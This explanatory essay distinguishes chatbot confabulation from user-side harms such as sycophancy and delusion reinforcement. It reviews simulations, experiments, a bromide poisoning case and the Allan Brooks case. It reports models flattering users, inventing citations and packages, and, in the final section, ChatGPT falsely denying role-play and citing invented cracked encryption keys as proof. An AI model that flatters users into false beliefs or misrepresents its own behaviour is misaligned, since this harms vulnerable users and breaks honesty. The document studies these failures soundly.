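# Model Errors and User-Side Harms in AI Safety Classification

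## What counts as a model error and what counts as a user-side harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate replies. Companies, regulators and researchers sort problems with these systems into categories, and the category tends to determine who works on a problem, how they measure it and which rule covers it. One category often includes both false statements by a model and conversations that leave a person worse off, for instance by strengthening a delusion. These are different problems, because a conversation can harm someone even when every statement in it is true.

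Two hypothetical exchanges show the difference. In the first, a lawyer asks for a precedent on late delivery of goods, and the model gives a case name, court, year and quotation. No court issued that ruling. Anyone with access to a legal database can confirm this in a minute, without knowing anything about the lawyer.

In the other, a man who has slept badly for weeks writes that the same grey car has stood across the street for three nights and that people are watching him. The model replies that this sounds frightening and that his alarm makes sense. It adds that many doorbell cameras record the street and that phone apps often share a user's location, and it suggests writing down the number plate of every car that stops. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the reply, but the advice gives the man a reason to keep watching the street.

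### The terms

A model error is a fault that a checker can find in the output itself, such as a false statement or an invented source. The best-known type is confabulation, which most people call hallucination, where the model confidently states false content, such as an invented ruling. A user-side harm is harm to the user that comes about through an exchange with a model, such as a firmer delusion, a poisoning or a lost job.

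A "user-side" harm is one that happens to the user, whoever is at fault. A company trained the model that answered the frightened man, and its choices may turn out to be the main cause of what happens to him. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies psychiatry's standard stress-vulnerability model, in which psychotic disorders emerge when a vulnerability (genes, early trauma, habits of thought) meets more stress than the person can adapt to. The paper treats the chatbot as a source of stress. On this model, a vulnerable user and a badly designed product can both be necessary for the harm, so the fact that the harm appears in the user doesn't settle who is responsible.

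Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can be a model error or a user-side harm. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, that is an ordinary model error. But much flattery can't be checked against a true answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy and defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the image that people want to have of themselves. The reply to the frightened man is closer to social sycophancy than to the Sydney case.

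A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against clear evidence. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) quotes the definition in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, which emphasizes that the belief does not change when conflicting evidence arrives. This describes how a person responds to evidence, so inspecting a chatbot's sentences cannot reveal a delusion. Delusion reinforcement therefore covers replies that strengthen a person's delusion, whether or not the replies are false. Anthropomorphic output, in which a model presents itself as having human traits, feelings or existence ("I missed you today"), can contribute to this reinforcement.

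The mechanism of a harm is how it came about, and the outcome is what happened to the person. Confabulation, for example, is a mechanism, and a strengthened delusion is an outcome. A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of categories for AI risks or harms. If a taxonomy lists confabulation and strengthened delusions as alternatives, some cases will fit both. An AI incident is an event, as recorded in a database or defined by law, in which an AI system contributed to harm.

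### From training to harm

Several steps lie between the training of a model and an injury to a person. Training shapes the output, the output enters a conversation, the conversation creates or confirms a belief, the person acts on the belief, and the action does harm. (Some harms skip the action. A person whose delusion has hardened is already worse off.)

The invented ruling leads to harm quickly. A single reply convinces the lawyer that the case is real, the lawyer files a brief, and a court imposes a penalty. Looking up the case before filing would have prevented this. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting invented cases that they believed were real.

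Tong and her co-authors propose a loop that would fit the frightened man's case, in which loneliness or anxiety brings a person to the chatbot, agreeable replies seem to confirm the worry, and the person returns with a stronger version of it, which the chatbot agrees with again. In their account, training on human approval drives this loop because it favours agreeable replies. They present this as a hypothesis, based on press reports, court documents and a published compilation of cases, and nobody has measured the loop in patients from start to finish. If they are right, looking things up would do little for the man, because doorbell cameras really do record the street.

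Crossing the truth of the output with what happens to the person gives four combinations. The examples are invented.

| | The person comes to no harm | The person comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The output is false | The model invents a ruling. The lawyer looks for it, finds nothing and deletes it. | The model invents the same ruling. The lawyer files it and the court imposes a fine. |
| The output contains no false statement | A woman whose former partner really does park outside gets the reply about cameras and number plates. Her list helps the police. | The frightened man gets the same reply. He stops sleeping, then stops going to work. |

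The model's text is identical within each row, so someone who examines only outputs can tell which row a case belongs to but not which column. A psychiatrist who examines only the patient can identify the column but needs the transcript to identify the row.

The rows are less distinct than they look in the table. The reply to the man could be called false, because endorsing a fear implies that it is correct. If the model had written "they are watching you", the case would certainly belong in the top row, and many real conversations contain such sentences. When the model only endorses the fear, a checker has to judge what the man will take the reply to mean, which depends on the man. So some cases do belong in the bottom right cell, even if there are fewer of them than a strict reading of each sentence would suggest.

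### Why models confabulate

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses pet photos to explain why some errors arise at this stage. Given enough labelled photos, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no program will learn to predict the animals' birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets, which follow consistent patterns, but they can't work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns in text.

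The research paper behind that account makes the comparison exact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then set up a yes-or-no test. Half the test items come from the training distribution, which they generously assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from $E$; the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can sit this test if one counts it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of items it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ for the share of errors in the text it generates. Then

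$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The fraction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 wrong dates compete with one right date. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability that the model places on the texts it counts as valid and the probability that the training distribution places on them. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must generate false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the test. A related bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

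The proof applies to any model that developers fit to the overall distribution of language, not only to the next-word predictors that OpenAI's plain-language account describes.

Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". The second cause is that developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that abstains has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini ranks above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini if only accuracy is counted, even though it gave far more wrong answers. It answered 24% of questions correctly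 and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

As a remedy, the paper proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. These would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and each wrong answer would lose it $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

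Researchers disagree about whether confabulation can be eliminated. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, relies on an earlier proof that every computable model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues hold that this is inevitable only for base models, the raw product of pretraining. They offer a counterexample of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they define hallucination differently. The proof that Cossio relies on allows one correct output for each input and counts anything else as hallucination, which would normally include abstaining. Kalai and colleagues don't count abstaining, and their definition is more useful because a made-up answer and an "I don't know" are very different failures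 for the lawyer.

In this explanation, the error rate depends on the model, the training data and the facts, not on the person who reads the output. One could estimate it for a model that had never had a user.

### How often current models do it

There is no single hallucination rate, because the figure depends heavily on the denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose current version dates from October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model with the best overall score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. But the test's official "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, which here is about 12 out of 21, or 57%.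 The lowest rate on the test is 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of 8%, which is possible because a model that mostly declines to answer gets a low rate however little it knows.

These numbers show that confabulation remains common on hard factual questions. They don't predict how often an ordinary chat contains a falsehood, because the test no longer includes questions that had become too easy.

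The rate of invented software packages (bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name) is a second measure. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests. Wider surveys show more variation. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models, but that range means little unless we know what questions were asked and what denominator was used.

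Fake references, the fault in the lawyer's exchange, have become much less common. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models. One was a 2023 finding that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. Many findings about sycophancy had also faded, but models' tendency to praise work more when the user has said they like it had grown stronger. Progress on false statements evidently does not guarantee progress on flattery, and by 2026 United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* was arguing that the danger of chatbots lies in agreement rather than error.

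### How the words became tangled

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. AI researchers borrowed the word for fluent output with no basis in fact, and by 2023 the Merriam-Webster dictionary had an entry for the new meaning. Some clinicians objected because a language model has no senses and therefore no perceptions, and because they disliked naming a software fault after a symptom of serious illness. Commenters on a risk profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a different objection, which was that the word attributes human characteristics to a machine.

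The proposed replacement was "confabulation", which NIST adopted for one of its risk categories. In neurology, the word describes patients who fill gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. It fits better because the error is producing a false account, not perceiving something that isn't there. But it is also borrowed from medicine, so the complaints about stigma and human characteristics still apply, though somewhat less strongly. Researchers have mostly kept "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues use it throughout while noting that it "differs fundamentally" from human perceptual experience, and Cossio adds a similar caution.

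In November 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. The term "AI psychosis" spread in mid-2025, when news outlets began to report on users who had come to believe that a chatbot was conscious or had revealed a conspiracy to them. It is not a diagnosis, and several psychiatrists have criticised it because the reported cases centre on delusions and mostly lack other features of psychosis, such as hallucinations and disordered thought. Hudon and Stip use it strictly as a descriptive label. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" because they consider it more precise about origins, but they say they do not mean "induced" causally. This is hard to defend, because most readers will take "induced" to mean "caused".

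The term "AI psychosis" adds to the confusion because it is built like "AI hallucination", in which the AI is what supposedly hallucinates. A reader who knows that phrase will naturally take "AI psychosis" to mean a disorder of the machine, and people do use it loosely for systems that behave erratically. In the clinical literature, however, the person is the one who is ill. Tong and colleagues have to specify whether they mean the patient's hallucinations or the chatbot's. They also report that sensory hallucinations are uncommon in the cases called AI psychosis.

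## A simulation that separates false answers from flattering ones

Chatbots often flatter and make false statements in the same conversation, so a transcript rarely shows which of the two strengthened a delusion. A simulation can include one without the other. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations between chatbots and a user who draws correct inferences from what she reads. They found that a bot that reports only true facts can still make her almost certain of something false by choosing facts that suit her opinions.

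### How the simulated conversations work

The user is Bayesian, which means that she revises her beliefs with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then reads a news item of a kind that would appear 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

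$$\text{new odds of danger} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{item}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{item}\mid\text{safe})} = 1 \times \frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 60%. An equally strong item in favour of safety would divide the odds by 1.5 and return her to 50%.

Vaccine safety is the paper's own example, and in the simulated world vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

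1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The bot privately draws two facts from the world. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true belief and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The bot makes a claim about one of the two facts, truthfully or not.
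4. The user updates her belief with Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot flatters in a given round, which means choosing the reply that most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately. Nothing in this procedure favours the false belief over the true one. Chandra and colleagues compared four bots:

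| Bot | What it does |
|---|---|
| Impartial (π = 0) | Always reports a randomly chosen fact accurately |
| Sycophantic | With probability π, makes whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, even if the claim is false |
| Randomly hallucinating | With probability π, makes a random claim that depends neither on the facts nor on the user's opinion |
| Factual sycophant | With probability π, reports whichever of its two true facts best supports the user's opinion |

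The randomly hallucinating bot shows how much damage false claims do without flattery, while the factual sycophant shows the damage from flattery alone. The factual sycophant resembles a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but whose training still rewards it for pleasing people.

Users start with 50% confidence in the false belief, and a conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user's confidence in it reached at least 99%. They chose these numbers arbitrarily. They report that a different starting belief or threshold changes the overall rates but not how the conditions compare.

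### What the users came to believe

The "naive" user assumes that every bot is impartial. She almost never spirals with an impartial bot, but the rate rises with π and reaches 0.5 at π = 1, where the bot is always sycophantic. That bot's replies reflect only her own opinion, but she takes them as evidence about the world, so she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. According to the paper, the opinion she states first decides which one she comes to believe. But under the paper's settings, one reply raises her confidence only to 60%, so chance in the next few rounds also matters.

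Random hallucination also causes spirals, but at every π above zero it causes significantly fewer than sycophancy with invented claims. The factual sycophant causes fewer than either, but its rate is significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 and keeps rising as π increases.

The "informed" user knows the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π and the safety of vaccines together. This works quite well against a bot that invents evidence. If the bot flatters constantly, she notices, discounts what it tells her and stays near 50%. Her spiral rate is significantly above the baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it falls once π reaches about 0.6.

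The informed user's spiral rate keeps rising with π when she talks to the factual sycophant. It is significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2, and this bot misleads informed users more than the hallucinating bots do. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the bot selects true statements, because these leave weaker statistical evidence than invented ones.

These effects on informed users are small. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that the paper's chart for them has an axis that stops at 0.015, while the axis for naive users goes up to 0.6. A standard result in probability theory explains why. If a user starts at 50% confidence and her assumptions about the bot are correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user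 because her assumption about the bot is wrong. So the paper's large effects come from someone who reasons perfectly about a source she has misunderstood, which is a weaker result than "ideal Bayesians" in the title suggests.

These rates depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues picked arbitrarily, so one can't multiply the rates by a number of users. They argue that even a slight increase is dangerous when a billion people use chatbots, which would be right if the increase had been measured.

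### Why selected truths can be enough

The calculations in this subsection are not in the paper, but they use its settings and its naive user.

An impartial bot reports a fact in favour of the false belief in 40% of rounds. When the user has just said that vaccines are dangerous, a factual sycophant reports such a fact if at least one of its two facts supports that belief, which happens $1-(3/5)^2 = 64\%$ of the time. Each such fact multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5. Since $1.5^{12} \approx 130$, 12 more facts for the false belief than against it raise her confidence in it from 50% to just over 99%, while 11 more leave it slightly below 99%.

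The bot also flatters her when she says that vaccines are safe. It then has a suitable fact in $1-(2/5)^2 = 84\%$ of rounds and reports one for the false belief in only 16%. If $p$ is her current confidence in the false belief and the bot always flatters, the chance that the next fact supports that belief is

$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48\,p .$$

At $p$ = 50% this chance is 40%, the same as for an impartial bot, so at the start of a conversation the flattery makes no difference on average. The chance exceeds one half once $p$ is above about 71%. Below that point the facts tend to lead her back to the truth, and above it the false belief tends to grow. If she sees three more misleading facts than accurate ones early on, $p$ reaches 77%. With this bot, about 15% of naive users eventually reach 99% confidence in the false belief, compared with less than 1% for an impartial bot.

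The tipping point depends on how often the bot flatters and on whether it may invent facts.

| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point if the bot may invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 53% | 76% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

A ban on false claims therefore helps a lot, especially if the bot flatters only half the time. If a factual bot flatters in fewer than about 42% of rounds, there is no tipping point, and a false belief tends to shrink however strong it is. The extra spirals that Chandra and colleagues found with a factual bot at low values of π come from runs of bad luck. Flattery makes these spirals more likely because it slows the user's return to the truth.

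The ban does least for people who are already convinced. A user who starts the conversation 95% sure of something false is past every tipping point in the table, and a truthful but agreeable bot will tend to make her more certain. The frightened man who thinks the grey car is watching him may be in this position.

It is unclear where real chatbots fall in the table. Chandra and colleagues suggest a π of 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in the same test dropped a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Giving way to an objection is also a different behaviour from selecting facts, so the test is at best a rough guide to π.

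Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, found a related threshold with a different kind of model, which treats belief as a quantity that changes continuously. In its simplest version,

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H ,$$

where $H$ is the logarithm of the odds of the false belief. The number $a$ is the strength of the feedback, which they define as the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. The other term, with strength $r$, pulls the user back towards indecision. Near $H = 0$ the right-hand side is roughly $(a - 2r)H$, so a small leaning fades if $a$ is below $2r$ and grows if it is above. In the second case the user settles into one of two firm beliefs, and the feedback sustains whichever it is.

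In this model too, a sycophant that selects real data is harder to counter than one that hallucinates. Better sources fix the hallucinating bot but do little about cherry-picking. Strong independent evidence can correct the user's beliefs. Ghosh and his co-authors also propose a simple check: start several separate conversations from an undecided position, lean a slightly different way in each, and see whether the bot supplies conflicting evidence. They did not fit the model to any data, and they built the feedback into the equation, so the model is not evidence that the feedback exists. In the model, the danger depends on the bot's sycophancy multiplied by the user's responsiveness to flattery, so a user who is indifferent to flattery is safe even with a very sycophantic bot.

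### What the model leaves out

The Decoder's title, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, is too strong because a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. According to the article, the biggest caveat is how far the simulation is from real-world conditions.

The simulation assumes that the user hears about vaccines only from the bot. If she also learned one impartial fact per round from another source, such as a doctor or a newspaper, then by the same arithmetic the tipping point for an always-flattering factual bot would rise from 71% to 92%. With two outside facts per round, there would be no tipping point. The model therefore describes an isolated user, which may be realistic for some of the people at risk, but it doesn't fit someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines and also talks with friends.

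The model also allows only two possible beliefs, and its endpoint is a level of confidence. Someone who is 99% confident of a falsehood isn't necessarily deluded, let alone psychotic. A delusion resists contrary evidence, but the simulated user would give up her belief if she received enough facts against it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only belief formation and leaves out other reported symptoms, such as withdrawing from friends and spending excessive time with the chatbot.

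They nevertheless call the ideal reasoner an upper bound on how well people can resist, arguing that if she is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that ordinary people are too. This doesn't quite follow, because a stubborn person can be harder to mislead than a Bayesian. A user who ignores most of what a chatbot tells her learns little from it, but it also can't talk her into much.

The simulated bot flatters the user's new opinion as soon as she changes her mind, whatever it said before. Real chatbots seem to behave differently. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used an automated classifier to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, then tested how well those messages predicted later ones by either party. A model in which chatbot and user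 influence each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user, which supports the idea of a loop.

But on average, the largest influence was the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or two, while a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it. If that is right, a chatbot that stopped flattering the user could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its earlier messages. The evidence is correlational, so something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could explain part of the pattern. The data also come from volunteers who mostly felt that chatbots had harmed them.

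### Experiments with people

Batista and Griffiths tested the selection effect directly. Their analysis assumes that a Bayesian, like the naive user, mistakes examples chosen to fit her guess for a fair sample of the world. They show that such users get no closer to the truth on average, even as each grows more certain of her guess.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. An example such as 8-10-12 follows the rule, but it also fits the wrong guess that each number is two more than the last. After three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had no special instructions about which examples to give, 5.9% of participants had found the rule, and confidence had risen by 5.4 points out of 100. When the bot instead presented random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found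 the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A five-minute number puzzle has little in common with a delusion, and more people dropped out of the random condition. Still, false statements can't explain the large difference in discovery, because the examples obeyed the rule.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs closer to those at issue. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argued that the theory was true. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a further study, the model was also told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by only 4.55 points. The share of the model's checkable claims that were clearly false fell from about 23% to 6%.

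Part of this improvement came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, the constrained version kept 64% of the original effect. In the most accurate quarter of the constrained conversations, belief still rose by about five points. This fits the simulation's result that truthfulness reduces the problem without removing it. However, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade, while the simulation's factual sycophant only agrees, so the experiment supports the claim about selected truths more than the claim about flattery.

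The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They stated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. Yet the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas users who gave every argument equal weight would have moved further towards their initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chats would have the opposite effect. Even a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not push people further apart than they were without any chat.

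Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to people expecting flattery and allowing for it, much as the informed user does. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than weekly converged less. The result seriously challenges the assumption that sycophancy makes most users more extreme, but it is weaker evidence against spirals. The chats lasted at most four minutes, and each concerned a new decision, so nobody could return day after day with a stronger version of the same belief. An average can also hide a minority who move the other way. In the calculation above, most users of the always-flattering factual bot move towards the truth, but about 15% become certain of a falsehood.

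Studies of personal conflicts have had less reassuring results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic with non-sycophantic replies about such conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people. The sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann object that such comparisons do not show what would have happened without any AI. Their objection matters for judging chatbots as a whole, but it matters less for judging sycophancy, because the relevant alternative there is a chatbot that doesn't flatter.

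*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of quarrel to test whether a warning helps. The 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict for eight turns, and some saw a banner stating that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, but it did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they intended to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence interval for feeling right extends to a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations.

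Warnings appear more effective in the simulation, where informed users spiral far less often than naive ones. But the informed user tracks the bot's replies over 100 rounds and calculates how much to discount each one, which no one reading a warning banner does. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He suspected at one point that his chatbot was sycophantic, but his delusion continued. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings left that feeling unchanged. The simulated user only weighs evidence, so the model cannot represent this effect.

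## Two documented cases: a bromide poisoning and a mathematical delusion

In 2025, doctors described a man who became psychotic after consulting ChatGPT and replacing his table salt with bromide. The same year, a Canadian recruiter told reporters that ChatGPT had convinced him he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT may not have told the first man anything false, but it made many false statements to the recruiter. Classifying the first case as false information and the second as flattery could therefore be a mistake.

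### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had been reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that all the advice concerned sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

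Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was once common because many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. In the early 20th century, it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. It became rare after US regulators ended the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989, so a doctor today would not suspect it first. The patient also said at first that he took no medicines or supplements.

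The hospital's usual blood test registers high levels of bromide as chloride, so the man's chloride level appeared to be 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal maximum of 108, even though he had given up chloride. Doctors use the chloride level to calculate the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate and is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. A result that far below zero suggested that the chloride reading was false, and after talking to poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromism was the most likely cause. A dedicated test measured his bromide level at 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

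During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid and began to see and hear things that weren't there. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him intravenous fluids, electrolytes, and the antipsychotic risperidone. His symptoms improved over three weeks as his blood readings returned to normal. The doctors tapered off the risperidone before he left, and he was still stable without it two weeks later.

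The outcome was psychiatric, but nothing in the case report suggests that ChatGPT encouraged his suspicions about the neighbour. A piece of information led him to buy bromide, which made him psychotic. No one could have argued him out of the psychosis while the bromide was still in his blood. He also had a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause psychiatric symptoms on its own, but his extreme bromide level makes bromide a much more likely explanation.

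The subtitle of Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a man who "ended up hospitalized with psychosis" after asking ChatGPT about cutting out table salt. This is accurate but omits the bromide, so a reader who has heard of AI psychosis could easily conclude that the conversation itself made him ill. In a sense he does fit the AI psychosis label, since he had psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that the hallucinations of bromism are more relevant to psychiatrists than the AI that "stole the stage".

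### What the missing chat log leaves open

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation and accept that they will never know exactly what the man read. They infer from the timing that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that chloride can be swapped with bromide. The doctors think this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning, in which case the statement may well have been true.

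They also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The response included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have asked. The test shows that the man could have received such an answer, but not that he did, because ChatGPT's replies vary and depend on what the user has already written.

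The classification depends on what he asked. If he asked what to eat instead of salt and ChatGPT recommended bromide, the answer was false and dangerous, and any toxicologist with the transcript could identify the error. If he asked a general question about chemistry, ChatGPT may have answered correctly, and he made the dangerous decision to apply the answer to food. If he had mentioned his diet earlier and then received an answer about chemistry, every sentence of it could have been true, but leaving out a warning would have been a serious fault.

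Eichenberger and colleagues warn that ChatGPT can generate "scientific inaccuracies" and spread "decontextualized information". Their evidence fits the second warning better, since they have no example of an inaccurate sentence from ChatGPT.

When Live Science covered the case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man thought he was doing a nutrition experiment, not treating an illness, so the disclaimer would probably have seemed irrelevant to him even if he had read it.

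### Three weeks of chronoarithmics

The mathematical case is much better documented. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT in May 2025. CNN reviewed the chats for Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also read them with Brooks's permission. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces several long messages with their dates. His lawyers chose those messages, and the complaint's allegations about OpenAI's motives are unproven, but journalists who saw the chats quote many of the same passages.

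Brooks told NPR (2026) that he had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. On 6 May he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number, which it did correctly. When he remarked that the mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Milton (2026) found in *Man vs. Machine* that only 36 messages separated the first question about pi from a reply comparing Brooks's ideas with those of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

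He was doubtful from the start. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he had never finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Some of the early encouragement also came from four old friends, who were enthusiastic about the screenshots he sent them.

The praise soon seemed to have evidence behind it. Brooks's idea was that numbers change over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested applying it to the knapsack problem, a classic puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Brooks had no training in computer science, so ChatGPT guided him through Python programs that he didn't understand. His laptop ran them for hours, which must have looked like an independent test. But he depended on ChatGPT to interpret the results, and it called them groundbreaking.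 It then moved on to cryptography and claimed he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys.

On 13 May Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-play that existed only inside their conversation. He was essentially right, and an honest answer might have ended the episode after a week. ChatGPT replied that it was not role-playing, cited the cracked keys as proof, and said his code would work just as well outside the chat. It had used an invented result to support a false claim about its own behavior, and that claim made its next results more believable.

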